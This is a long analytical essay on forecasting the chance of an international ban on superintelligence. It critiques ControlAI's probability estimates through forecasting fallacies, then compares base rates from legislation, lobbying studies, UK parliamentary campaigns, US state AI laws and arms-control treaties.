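According to the same footnote, the probabilities came mostly from gut feeling. In the online discussion of the post, one of the authors explained that two of them had guessed separately and both arrived at figures close to 10 and 30 percent. This author first estimated the chance of passing each barrier, assuming ControlAI had passed the earlier ones, but grew worried that adding barriers can push any estimate down, and went back to an overall guess. That guess was still somewhat lower than the one the author would have made before thinking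 about the barriers.

The post's first title claimed a 10 percent chance of banning superintelligence for $50 million a year. Readers complained that the footnote was the only argument for this claim, and that the post didn't explain why $500 million would buy a 30 percent chance rather than 3 or 0.3 percent. Some asked for a forecasting record, even if it was just old annual reports whose forecasts of costs and results had mostly come true. Another reader defended the figures, saying that people on that forum often use gut-level probabilities to express confidence. The authors answered that any model of something as unpredictable as public opinion ultimately relies on guesses. They changed the title but kept the figures in the text.

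They are right that someone has to guess. But the post gives only the total, and a separate guess for each barrier would have shown readers where they disagreed with ControlAI. At least one author had made such guesses.

It also gives no number of years. One reader asked whether the 10 percent was for one year of spending or several, and Miotti and colleagues write only that they mean "the next few years". A 10 percent chance in each year would give ControlAI a 41 percent chance over five years. A 10 percent chance over the whole five years would be about 2 percent a year, and the price would be $250 million.

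Another question was whether AI companies would lobby harder against a better-funded ControlAI. Miotti replied that his estimate already allows for heavier lobbying as the companies get closer to superintelligence, and that ControlAI's budget would not change that lobbying much. Amadori added that the industry already spends hundreds of millions of dollars, so it could hardly multiply its spending by a hundred, as ControlAI could.

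Amadori also argued that the decision to raise public awareness does not depend on such probabilities. In his view, humanity will almost certainly die without a global ban, and every plan he has seen for getting one needs mass awareness. But even if a ban requires mass awareness, achieving it could still leave the chance of a ban at 10 percent or 0.1 percent. A donor choosing between two campaigns for a ban has to judge which one raises that chance more.

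### How small errors add up

To get the chance that all six steps happen, a forecaster multiplies their conditional probabilities, as in the formula for P(doom). If every step has the same chance, the results are:

| Chance of each step | Chance that all six happen |
|---|---|
| 85% | 38% |
| 82% | 30% |
| 70% | 12% |
| 68% | 10% |
| 60% | 4.7% |
| 50% | 1.6% |

ControlAI's lower figure corresponds to a 68 percent chance at every step, and its higher figure to 82 percent. Few people could say with confidence whether 68 or 82 percent is the better estimate of the chance that governments will understand the risk well enough.

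Estimating each step also reveals an assumption behind the total that readers can dispute without knowing anything about advertising. More money can help with the first four barriers, but the last two depend mainly on governments. The overall chance cannot be higher than the chance of passing those two once ControlAI has passed the first four. Anyone who accepts the 30 percent estimate must therefore believe that, after extinction risk has become a leading public issue, governments have at least a 30 percent chance of staying focused on it and agreeing an effective ban.

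ControlAI has evidence for the early steps, such as how many lawmakers sign its statement after a briefing. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, lgonza, a member of a group that works with ControlAI, puts that share at about half in the United Kingdom. Even measurable steps are uncertain, though. Miotti and colleagues calculate that $16 million of advertising would buy between 700 million and 5.3 billion views, depending on the price. ControlAI has no comparable data for the final step, an international ban.

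### Why a chain can come out too low

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages Trump had to get through and gave each a 50 percent chance. By the following March, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's method would then have given Trump a 25 percent chance, but prediction markets, where people bet on such events, put it at 74 percent.

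Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, used this case to describe what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. He concedes that a low estimate may have been reasonable in 2015, but he objects to how Silver reached it and names three ways such a method goes wrong.

Forecasters may estimate later steps without assuming that the earlier ones have happened. A Trump who has won four stages is a stronger candidate than the one Silver imagined in 2015, so his chance at the fifth should be higher. Yudkowsky thinks that even people who know this rarely adjust enough, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than seeing it happen. Forecasters can make the same mistake with ControlAI's sixth barrier if they picture today's China and White House. By that point in the chain, something must have happened to make extinction from AI a top-ten issue in several major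 countries.

The adjustment can also go downwards. One of ControlAI's readers argued that earlier warnings about AI had led people to found OpenAI and Anthropic, and that governments may race to build superintelligence once they learn how powerful it could be. If so, passing the fourth barrier could make the sixth harder to pass.

Forecasters may also leave out other ways of reaching the goal. ControlAI's first three barriers concern ControlAI itself, but governments could adopt a ban after an accident even if ControlAI had collapsed years earlier. Multiplying the chances of clearing all six barriers gives the chance of a ban through this campaign, which is lower than the total chance of a ban.

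Finally, people tend to avoid extreme probabilities, so a long enough list of steps can make almost anything look unlikely. *Generalization and the multiple stage fallacy* considers a claim that deserves a 90 percent probability but is split into parts given 95 percent each. With two dozen parts, treated as independent, the product is only 29 percent. Each part would need 99.6 percent for the product to reach 90 percent, and most people would hesitate to give a number that high.

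A recent dispute shows how hard it is to tell whether someone has made these mistakes. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog estimated a 2.6 percent chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers humanity by multiplying the probabilities of five stages (0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8). He said he had made each stage conditional on the ones before it. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied that saying this doesn't guarantee he did it, and that the stages leave out other dangers, such as people using an obedient AI to commit mass murder. Bentham's Bulldog did give misuse a separate estimate of 8 percent. The total for misalignment depends heavily on the three middle stages, and would be 9 percent if each were 50 percent.

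Harms also shows that the method can just as easily exaggerate a danger. Suppose humanity has to survive superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, and a forecaster with no particular knowledge of any one year gives each a 99 percent chance of survival. Together, these estimates imply a 63 percent chance of extinction, though the forecaster never had a reason to expect it.

Some people dispute that working in stages is a fallacy. Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics, the freezing of dead bodies for later revival, would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016), Kaufman answered that he had made his steps conditional and had looked for other paths, but found none that seemed likely. He added that businesses routinely use this method to predict how many people who see an offer will buy, and that it works better than guessing the total.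 A reader of Yudkowsky's essay quoted a comment from Kaufman's Facebook page by a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, who recalled that its best forecasters used stages all the time.

Kaufman's business example only partly fits ControlAI. A company can observe thousands of customers at each stage and correct its estimates. ControlAI can do the same with briefings and advertisements, but it can't make repeated attempts at an international ban.

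### Why a story can come out too high

People can also overestimate the probability of a chain of events because they don't multiply the probabilities of its steps. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (van Gelder, 2016) discusses Yudkowsky's argument as a possible explanation for this opposite mistake. Ten independent steps with a 90 percent chance each have only a 35 percent chance of all succeeding, which is much lower than many people would expect.

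A vivid story makes it more tempting to rate a series of events as more likely than one of the events in it. Suppose a forecaster gives a ban by 2035 a 5 percent chance. Someone then describes a future where an AI system shuts down a national power grid in 2029, Washington and Beijing hold emergency talks, and the talks lead to a ban by 2035. The forecaster finds the story convincing and gives it an 8 percent chance. But every future that fits the story includes a ban by 2035, so the story cannot be more likely than the ban. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

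The planning fallacy has the same effect. People underestimate how long their own projects will take because they picture the plan going as intended and forget about illnesses, lost votes and quarrels between allies. A campaign group estimating its own chance of success is especially likely to make this mistake. jefftk recommends working in stages partly because it makes people think about what has to go right.

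Forecasters usually correct an estimate that is too low by looking for alternative paths, but this can also make the estimate too high. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* warns that someone can make an event look likely by listing many ways it might happen and slightly overestimating the chance of each. If a forecaster gives each of ten independent paths to a ban a 5 percent chance, the total chance of a ban is about 40 percent. If 1 percent is closer to the truth for each path, the total is under 10 percent.

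### How wording changes an estimate

In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Koehler report that people judge an event more probable when its description lists ways it could happen, and less probable when they see a list of alternatives to it. Psychologists call describing an event in more detail "unpacking" it. For example, people tend to give a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" than to death from "natural causes", although both descriptions mean the same thing.

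Considering specific ways an event could happen can raise even experienced people's estimates of its probability. In one experiment, researchers gave a fictional missing-person case to 32 men who had experience in planning searches. Those who first considered five ways the person could have left the search area gave a higher probability that the person was outside it than those who had considered scenarios inside the area. Most of the men also gave the separate scenarios probabilities that added up to more than their estimate for the whole.

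Extra detail can also lower an estimate. When psychologists asked people how likely a businessman was to trade with a European country, naming typical countries made no difference, but naming unusual ones reduced the estimate. Macchi, Osherson and Krantz found in *A note on superadditive probability judgment* that, under some conditions, people's estimates for all the possibilities can add up to less than 100 percent. Some people judged how likely it was that alcohol freezes at a lower temperature than gasoline, and others judged the reverse. The average answers added up to less than 100 percent, although one of the statements must be true unless the freezing points are identical.

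A supporter of a ban can raise other people's estimates of its chance by listing ways it might come about, such as an accident, a summit or a public revolt, and an opponent can lower them by listing obstacles, such as a hostile Congress, a Chinese refusal or a secret project. Listing the steps a ban requires also lowers estimates, because each step is a way to fail. This may be why the ControlAI author's guess fell after going through the barriers. The experiments don't show whether the lower guess was more accurate, because they compared people's answers only with each other, and no one knows the true chance of a ban.

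The scale people answer on also affects their estimates, especially of small probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) estimated the risk of various catastrophes. In a related survey, it gave members of the public examples of odds, from 1 in 2 for a coin toss to 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president. Their median estimate was 1 in 15 million for human extinction before 2100 and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. People who answered in percentages had given far higher figures, and the size of the gap surprised the organisers. One organiser thought the scale would affect experts and superforecasters less, because they had mostly formed their views already or were more used to working with probabilities.

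The institute says in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that people usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but give it too much weight when asked to think about it. It therefore planned to look for better ways of asking about such events. For now, someone who has never considered a ban on superintelligence may underestimate its chance, while someone who has just spent an hour estimating it may overestimate it.

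### How accurate forecasts of unlikely events are

In a three-year tournament, thousands of people forecast hundreds of geopolitical events, and the events happened roughly as often as their probabilities implied. The forecasters were overconfident by about 3 percent, mostly in their most confident forecasts. A forecast of 2 percent is a very confident forecast that something will not happen, so such events may happen somewhat more often than forecasters say.

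Good forecasters can nevertheless distinguish between small probabilities. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2017), by Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues, found that rounding off forecasts from a large geopolitical tournament made them less accurate. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, Friedman said that precision generally helped most with very small probabilities, and that the difference between 5 and 2 percent can matter a great deal for policy. But the tournament's questions had deadlines and clear answers, so forecasters could learn from their mistakes. They have far less to learn from when they estimate the chance of a worldwide ban on a technology that does not yet exist.

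Betting markets tend to err in the opposite direction from overconfident forecasters. Gamblers often pay too much for outsiders and too little for favourites, which economists call the favourite-longshot bias. In a prediction market, such prices can persist because traders earn little by correcting them. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if governments ban superintelligence within five years sells for 3 cents, but the real chance is 1 percent. A trader who bets against the ban must put up 97 cents and can expect to get back 99, a profit of about 2 percent over five years and far less than a savings account would earn. A price of 3 cents for a distant, unlikely ban is therefore weak evidence that its chance is 3 percent rather than 1.

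Checking a forecaster's record for probabilities this low takes many forecasts. Someone who gives 1 percent to each of 100 events expects one of them to happen. If the real chance of each is 3 percent, there is about a one in five chance that at most one happens, in which case the forecaster will look well calibrated.

With 260 independent forecasts, a reasonable test is to reject the 1 percent figure if six or more of the events happen. If the real chance is 1 percent, this test wrongly rejects the figure about 5 percent of the time. If the real chance is 3 percent, it correctly rejects the figure about 79 percent of the time. A forecaster who makes ten such forecasts a year would need 26 years to collect enough of them. Testing forecasts about AI policy would take even longer because they are not independent, since a single election can change the outcome of many at once.

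Telling 10 percent from 30 percent with similar reliability takes far fewer forecasts, about 25. ControlAI could therefore build the record its readers asked for by publishing forecasts of its own results, such as how many lawmakers will sign or speak in a debate. A good record on those questions would make its estimates for the early steps more credible, though it would be little evidence of whether China will join a treaty. The campaign's outcome won't settle the matter either, because if no ban comes, that result will have been likely under both a 10 percent estimate and a 1 percent estimate.

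### A way to make the estimate

A forecaster should begin by defining the event and setting a date. The example here is a ban that the United States and China adopt and enforce by the end of 2031, with a well-funded campaign working for it until then. Writing down an overall guess before listing any steps helps. If the steps later give a very different answer, the forecaster can look for the step responsible and decide which figure to change.

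The list of steps should be short, and each step should be something that could really fail. To estimate a step's chance, the forecaster describes the world in which the earlier steps have happened. For China's agreement, that means voters in several countries are alarmed and Washington has just proposed a ban. The forecaster then adds the chance of any other plausible path to the same result, counting only futures that the main path has not covered. The numbers below are invented to show the method.

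| Step, given the earlier ones | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| The campaign makes AI extinction a top-ten issue in several major countries | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| The United States proposes a ban rather than something weaker | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| China agrees | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Both countries enforce the ban | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| **Ban through the campaign** | **0.9%** | **2.9%** | **7.0%** |
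| The campaign fails, but an accident leads the United States to propose a ban | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| **Ban through an accident, with the same chances of agreement and enforcement** | **0.5%** | **1.4%** | **2.6%** |
| **Total** | **1.4%** | **4.3%** | **9.6%** |

The accident path applies only where the campaign has failed, so its central figure is 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 1.4 percent. Changing each estimate by five or ten points can move the total from 1.4 to 9.6 percent. A forecaster who is too hopeful about politics in general will probably be too hopeful at every step. If the errors were unrelated, some would cancel out and the likely range would be narrower.

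The campaign's effect is the difference between this total and the chance of a ban without the campaign. If a ban could then come only through an accident, its chance would be 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 2.4 percent. The campaign therefore raises the chance from 2.4 to 4.3 percent, and the formula for the survival gain should use the 1.9-point difference. Miotti and colleagues do not say how likely they think a ban would be without more money for ControlAI, so readers cannot calculate this difference from their 10 percent figure.

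Several people should write down their own estimates before discussing them. The two ControlAI authors guessed separately, but they work for the same organisation and rely on much of the same evidence. Agreement between a former arms negotiator, a specialist on China and a lobbyist for an AI company would be stronger evidence. Half of the group can estimate the chance of a ban, and the other half the chance of no ban. If the two averages add up to much more or less than 100 percent, the wording of the question may be affecting the answers.

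Suppose five people estimate a policy's chance at 0.5, 1, 2, 5 and 20 percent. The median is 2 percent and the mean is 5.7 percent. Someone who thinks each of the five is equally likely to be right should use the mean to calculate an expected gain. But 4 of those 5.7 points come from the person who said 20 percent, so that person's reasons deserve the closest look.

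## Success rates of domestic laws and campaigns

After estimating a policy's chance of success step by step, a forecaster can compare the result with a base rate, the share of similar past attempts that succeeded. "Success rate" can mean how often proposals of a certain kind become law, or how much more often they become law when someone campaigns for them. If bills with a campaign pass 50 percent of the time, and the same bills would have passed 45 percent of the time without one, the campaign adds 5 percentage points. The formula for the survival gain needs this 5-point increase, but most published figures are pass rates like the 50 percent.

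### How often bills become law

The counts below come from LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *US Congress Legislature*; the Institute for Government, a British think tank; and *2025 State of State AI Policy* by MultiState, a firm that follows American state legislatures. A private member's bill is one introduced by a member of the UK Parliament who is not a minister.

| Proposals | Introduced | Became law | Rate | Source |
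|---|---|---|---|---|
| All measures in the US Congress, 2023–24 | 19,315 | 275 | 1.4% | LegiScan |
| UK private members' bills, 2010–24 | Over 2,500 | 110 | About 4% | Institute for Government |
| AI bills in US states, 2024 | 634 | 99 | 15.6% | MultiState |
| AI bills in US states, 2025 | 1,208 | 144 | 11.9% | MultiState |

Congress passed unusually few laws in 2023–24. Legis1, which tracks Congress, counts 504 laws in 2003–04, the most productive term of the past two decades. Even 504 laws would be only 2.6 percent of 19,315 measures. The rate also depends on how success is defined. Rogers (2025) gives 3.3 percent for 2023–24 because he counts 636 bills as passed, more than twice the number that became law.

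Most private members' bills fail because they never get enough time in Parliament. Only a quarter were scheduled for a second reading, the first debate on a bill's main idea. If all 110 bills that became law were in that quarter, about 18 percent of the scheduled bills passed. The estimate for a campaign that has already secured a debate should therefore start much higher than 4 percent. Luck also plays a part, because MPs enter a draw for favoured places. PoliticsHome reports that 395 MPs entered for 20 places in 2019. Only 7 of the 192 private members' bills in that session became law.

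A bill's chance of passing can depend more on who introduces it than on what it contains. Animal Ask, a research group that advises animal-welfare campaigns, looked at animal protection bills from one term of the Australian federal parliament and one term of the New South Wales parliament. Every government bill passed, and every private member's bill failed. Animal Ask attributes this to a two-party system with strong party discipline, which the United Kingdom shares. It expects the pattern to be weaker in the United States, where legislators vote against their party more often.

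Rates also differ greatly between American states. FiscalNote's *2026 States Session Recap Report* (2026) shows that by August 2026 Arkansas had enacted 176 of the 182 bills introduced there that year, and Colorado 436 of 626. Arkansas legislators meet in even years mainly to pass budgets, so the state's 97 percent rate does not indicate how likely a disputed AI law is to pass. On average, fewer than 15 percent of state bills become law, according to MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), so AI bills pass about as often as others.

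### What a campaign adds

To measure a campaign's effect, researchers need to know what would have happened without it. Animal Ask screened more than 4,500 database results for academic literature published since 2000 and found only 16 studies that gave a success rate for lobbying. Fourteen were observational studies of real campaigns, and their rates clustered around 50 percent. Animal Ask speculates that this is because most issues have lobbyists on both sides. If two groups oppose each other on each of 100 bills, there will be 100 winners and 100 losers, so the success rate will be 50 percent even if the lobbying never changed a vote.

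However, the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and his colleagues studied lobbying in Washington and concluded in 2009 that existing policy has a strong advantage. Legislators have little attention to spare. Opponents can raise doubts about a change's costs, while supporters have to build a coalition across parties. The people who control the agenda often benefit from the existing policy, which already reflects the strength of the lobbies on each side.

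This advantage can make lobbyists who defend existing policy look more effective than they are. If a ban on superintelligence had no chance in Congress this year, an AI company that lobbied against it would get the outcome it wanted, and a researcher might count that as a success even though the lobbying changed nothing. Groups also tend to lobby when they expect to win, so the success rate of past campaigns may be too high an estimate for a campaign that most lobbyists would never attempt.

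Other biases have opposite effects, and nobody knows which is larger. Journals are less likely to publish studies that find no effect, which makes lobbying look more effective than it is. But American research concentrates on the federal government and on prominent disputes, where lobbying probably has the least influence, so its effect may be understated.

Only one of the 16 studies measured what lobbying added. In an experiment, Daniel Bergan arranged for 72 New Hampshire state legislators to receive emails from an anti-smoking coalition about a bill for smoke-free workplaces, while 71 others received none. In a vote on whether to shelve the bill, 62 percent of the legislators who got the emails supported the bill, compared with 48 percent of the others. In the vote on final passage, the figures were 50 and 42 percent.

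With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 8 points about a third of the time. An 8-point rise in votes can pass a bill that is close to a majority but changes nothing if the bill is far short of one, so it is different from an 8-point rise in the chance of a law. A second experiment asked 399 state legislators how they would respond to an imaginary email from constituents. About a third said they would vote for the bill, but without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many would have done so anyway.

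Animal Ask advises against using any of the published rates to predict a campaign's effect, and prefers to ask specialists in the policy or forecasters with a good track record. Baumgartner has compared lobbying to the weather, because researchers can learn about the climate but cannot predict the weather on a particular day.

### Case studies and missing failures

Charity Entrepreneurship, an organisation that helps people start new charities, has used case studies to estimate how often policy campaigns succeed. The success rate was 48 percent in 84 road safety cases and 47 percent in 62 cases on food fortification, which means adding vitamins or minerals to common foods. Charity Entrepreneurship scaled both rates down before using them to predict the success of new campaigns.

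People rarely write case studies of campaigns that failed, so a collection of case studies can overstate the success rate. Suppose 10 of 100 campaigns succeed, and researchers write about 8 of the 10 successes and 9 of the 90 failures. The success rate among those 17 case studies is 47 percent, although the true rate is 10 percent.

A collection of famous victories would leave out failed campaigns such as the Center for AI Policy's. The center lobbied Congress for a licensing system for advanced AI and held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years. Congressional offices accepted its edits to three draft bills, but it ran out of money and closed without getting a licensing system.

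Even after being scaled down, Charity Entrepreneurship's estimates of a policy campaign's chance of success tended to range from 5 to 40 percent. For one campaign, a researcher there estimated that advocacy would raise the chance of success from 10 to 17.5 percent. The researcher described this 7.5-point increase as guesswork, based on case studies and on experience mostly outside the United States. One encouraging example was LEEP, a charity that campaigns against lead paint and achieved a policy change within six months.

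The same researcher thought that raising a policy's chance from 15 to 40 percent was about as easy as raising it from 1 to 5 percent. These increases are 25 and 4 percentage points, but they multiply the odds of success by similar factors, about 4 and 5.

If a campaign of a given strength always multiplies the odds by the same amount, one that raises a policy's chance from 10 to 17.5 percent would raise a ban's chance from 1 percent to only about 1.9 percent. Adding the full 7.5 points to the ban's chance would exaggerate the campaign's effect more than eightfold. To be worth the same effort, the ban would therefore have to add more than eight times as much to the chance of survival as the easier policy. Real campaigns needn't follow this rule exactly, but the percentage points gained on a popular policy are a poor guide to what the same effort would gain on an unlikely one.

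### ControlAI and eight British campaigns

ControlAI's work in the UK Parliament offers a more direct comparison. lgonza compared it with eight other British campaigns, chosen to differ in size, method and subject. They include campaigns by Greenpeace and a network of Conservative environmentalists, and a pledge on Palestine for local councillors. The table gives figures for ControlAI and three campaigns that sought parliamentary support for a particular measure: Zero Hour, which wants a climate and nature law; the People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on EU membership; and Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, which wanted binding climate targets.

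| Campaign | Supporters gained | Time | Staff working on Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | About 3 |
| Zero Hour | 246 parliamentarians | About 5.5 years | 1–2 |
| People's Pledge | 87 MPs | About 12 months | 3–5 |
| Big Ask | 412 signatures from MPs | 3.5 years | 10–20 |

lgonza concludes that ControlAI recruited supporters at or near the fastest rate of the group. But its 125 supporters include 32 members of devolved legislatures, such as the Scottish Parliament, and about half of the other 93 sit in the House of Lords. That leaves about 46 MPs, or just under 3 a month. Zero Hour recruited MPs at about the same rate, the People's Pledge at about 7 a month and the Big Ask at nearly 10.

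ControlAI did this with a small staff and no contacts in Parliament at the start, on a subject that few politicians had heard of. The other campaigns began with issues that the public already knew. Signing also meant different things in different campaigns. The Big Ask's MPs added their names to a parliamentary motion, which commits them to little. These allowances make ControlAI's result impressive, but they are matters of judgement. lgonza also belongs to a group that some of ControlAI's staff founded, and ControlAI had a chance to comment on the draft.

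Because all eight comparison campaigns are well known and were fairly successful, they are a demanding test of how fast ControlAI recruits supporters but a poor sample for estimating how often such support leads to a law. Even among these eight, lgonza's table lists legislation for only the Big Ask. Around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and 18 months after the campaign began the government announced a climate bill, which Parliament passed in 2008. lgonza also credits the People's Pledge with contributing to constitutional change.

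By May 2026, ControlAI's campaign had led to two debates in the House of Lords and a proposed amendment to a government bill. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs co-sponsored it, but the House of Commons had not yet considered it, and no law had resulted. ControlAI's supporters signed a statement that describes superintelligent AI as a threat to national and global security and asks for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, but they have not endorsed a ban.

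Support can also disappear at an election. The Conservative Environment Network had more than 130 MPs at its peak and 49 after the 2024 election. A campaign that needs ten years to win a law may have to replace many of its supporters in parliament during that time.

Ministers have far more control over which bills pass than the ordinary MPs and Lords on whom ControlAI concentrates. lgonza counts at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. If ControlAI's supporters can only introduce private members' bills, about 4 percent is a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that a bill passes. If they persuade the government to introduce a bill, as the Big Ask did, the chance is much higher. A forecaster would need a separate estimate of the chance that they persuade the government.

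### AI laws in the American states

American states have passed many AI laws, but few of them restrict the companies that build AI. Of the 144 that MultiState counted in 2025, 67 dealt with deepfakes. Another 27 imposed no duties, such as laws that set up study groups, and 22 applied only to public bodies. The remaining 28 placed duties on private companies that develop or use AI.

Those 28 laws amount to 2.3 percent of the 1,208 AI bills introduced. Many of those bills would not have bound companies, so 2.3 percent is not the pass rate for bills that would. MultiState even counts bills on self-driving cars as AI bills. New York's practice of introducing the same bill in both chambers also lowers the rate, because MultiState counts two bills but only one law.

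Passage rates for AI bills vary widely by subject. *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) examined 386 bills from 2025. By October, 38.6 percent of those on responsible governance had passed, compared with 15.5 percent of those on transparency and trust. Most of the transparency and trust bills were still pending, so their final rate could be higher. Denford and colleagues also found that more AI bills failed in states with highly educated populations. They think these states attempt more ambitious laws, which divide the people involved. This explanation is uncertain because they measured the states' education and income but not how ambitious each bill was.

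Most of the broadest AI bills have failed or been narrowed. In 2025, legislators introduced about a dozen bills that would have placed wide-ranging duties on businesses that use AI, and none of those against algorithmic discrimination became law. Virginia's came closest, but the governor vetoed it. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, then delayed it and replaced it with a narrower one, as National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) recounts. Texas legislators passed a bill that was similarly broad at first, but only after removing many of its duties on private companies. By 2026, lawmakers in 45 states had introduced more than 1,500 AI bills, and Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) describes a general move away from broad laws towards rules for particular products.

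The record for laws on frontier models, the most capable AI systems, is less discouraging. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down and to hire outside auditors. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill from the same state senator, Scott Wiener. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

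New York enacted its RAISE Act in December 2025. It requires a safety framework and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours, according to Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026). Orrick reported in April that the legislature had soon amended the act as the governor's office had asked. The amendments defined large frontier developers as only those with more than $500 million in revenue, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Nineteen States Pass AI Laws 2026* (2026). The act takes effect in January 2027, and the state's attorney general is hiring lawyers for a new unit to enforce it, according to Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026).

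In 2026, Illinois became the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier models, according to Transparency Coalition's *84 New State AI Laws Signal Growing Momentum for Child Safety* (2026). California's SB 1047, which failed two years earlier, had included the same requirement.

Three of these four frontier bills became law, but that 75 percent rate is a poor estimate of the next bill's chances because all four had already passed both chambers of a legislature. Bills that die in committee attract much less attention. Even a complete count would be small, since Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) put only 2.9 percent of the state AI bills it sorted by subject in its category for frontier and foundation models.

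### From modest laws to a ban

None of the frontier AI laws in California, New York or Illinois limits how capable an AI system may become. A ban would cost AI companies far more than publishing a safety framework does, so they would have more reason to fight it. In ordinary political conditions, a forecaster should therefore give a ban a lower chance than a modest safety law with similar support. The 12 percent success rate for all state AI bills is too high even as a starting point, because most of the laws it counts imposed no requirements on AI companies.

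The previous section's example gave a 30 percent chance that the United States would propose a ban rather than something weaker, and the state record bears on that estimate too. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 before a milder bill passed, and the Texas, Colorado and New York measures all became narrower. These are only four cases, and they are well known partly because they were controversial. Still, they suggest that public concern often produces a compromise, so a forecaster who keeps the 30 percent should be able to explain why a ban would not be weakened in the same way.

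Failure in one year doesn't rule out success later, as Wiener's second bill shows. If a bill had a 4 percent chance in each session and the results were independent, its chance of passing at least once in five sessions would be about 18 percent. But the same opponents may defeat it every time, which would lower that chance, while a change of government can raise it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress and six more governorships that month, so the rates from 2024 to 2026 may not last.

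Past bills provide the least guidance on what would happen after a disaster. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that politics stays much as it is, in which case an American ban has a 0.5 percent chance of passing, and a 10 percent chance of an AI accident alarming enough to raise the ban's chance to 20 percent. The overall chance is then 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 20, or about 2.5 percent, and about four fifths of that comes from the accident scenario. Counts of ordinary bills can help a forecaster choose the 0.5 percent figure, but not the 20 percent figure. They also cannot help estimate the chance of an international ban, because no state AI bill has needed China's agreement.

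## Success rates of treaties and technology bans

A worldwide ban on superintelligence would require rival governments to agree to it and comply for years, which no state AI law has required. Treaties are the closest record of how often rivals do this, but the record is short, and the success rate can vary widely depending on which treaties a forecaster counts.

### Ten attempts

The table lists ten attempts to restrict a weapon or technology worldwide, including failures. Each period runs from an early serious proposal to the year the treaty took legal effect. The starting year is partly a matter of judgement. For the Non-Proliferation Treaty it is 1958, when Ireland raised the idea at the United Nations. The verdicts on whether states obeyed the non-proliferation, biological and chemical treaties follow *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), which compares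 successes and failures from antiquity to the present.

| Attempt | From proposal to force | Leading powers | Obeyed? | What states gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy | Proposed 1946, never adopted | United States proposed it, Soviet Union refused | Never in force | Would have ended the American nuclear monopoly |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 9 years (1954–63) | United States, Soviet Union and Britain joined; France and China did not | Yes, by its members | Nuclear tests above ground and under water |
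| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 12 years (1958–70) | United States, Soviet Union and Britain from the start; France and China in 1992 | Mostly | Nuclear weapons, for states without them |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 7 years (1968–75) | United States, Soviet Union and Britain from the start; France and China in 1984 | Mostly, but the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme | Weapons of doubtful military use |
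| Chemical Weapons Convention | 25 years (1972–97) | United States, Russia and China joined | Mostly; Syria used gas | A weapon of some military use |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals | 6 years (1983–89) | United States, Soviet Union and Western Europe early; China in 1991 | Yes: about 98 percent of the chemicals have gone | A market of about $10 billion |
| Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases | 10 years (1995–2005) | United States never ratified; China had no target | By most members with targets, but world emissions rose | Some use of coal, oil and gas |
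| Human reproductive cloning | Treaty proposed 2001; only a non-binding UN declaration followed | No worldwide treaty; many national bans | No confirmed birth | Unknown, probably little |
| Heritable gene editing | Scientists called for a moratorium in 2015; no worldwide treaty | Many national bans | A scientist in China announced the first births in 2018 | Unknown |
| Autonomous weapons | Campaign since 2013; no treaty | United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules in 2026 | Never in force | Would cost a growing military advantage |

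Six of the ten attempts led to a treaty that entered into force. Those six took between 6 and 25 years from the first proposal, with a median of 9.5, so none would have met a five-year deadline.

Governments can agree on a treaty faster if they proceed without the countries that refuse to join. In 2007, a group of states frustrated by deadlocked consensus talks began separate negotiations on cluster munitions, with a two-year deadline and voting rules that gave no single state a veto. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, report that 111 states signed the resulting convention. The United States, Russia and China did not, and Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions. Wan and colleagues recommend the same approach for autonomous weapons, hoping that the standard will spread. This approach could not work for a superintelligence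 ban, because the countries outside it might be the ones best able to build superintelligence.

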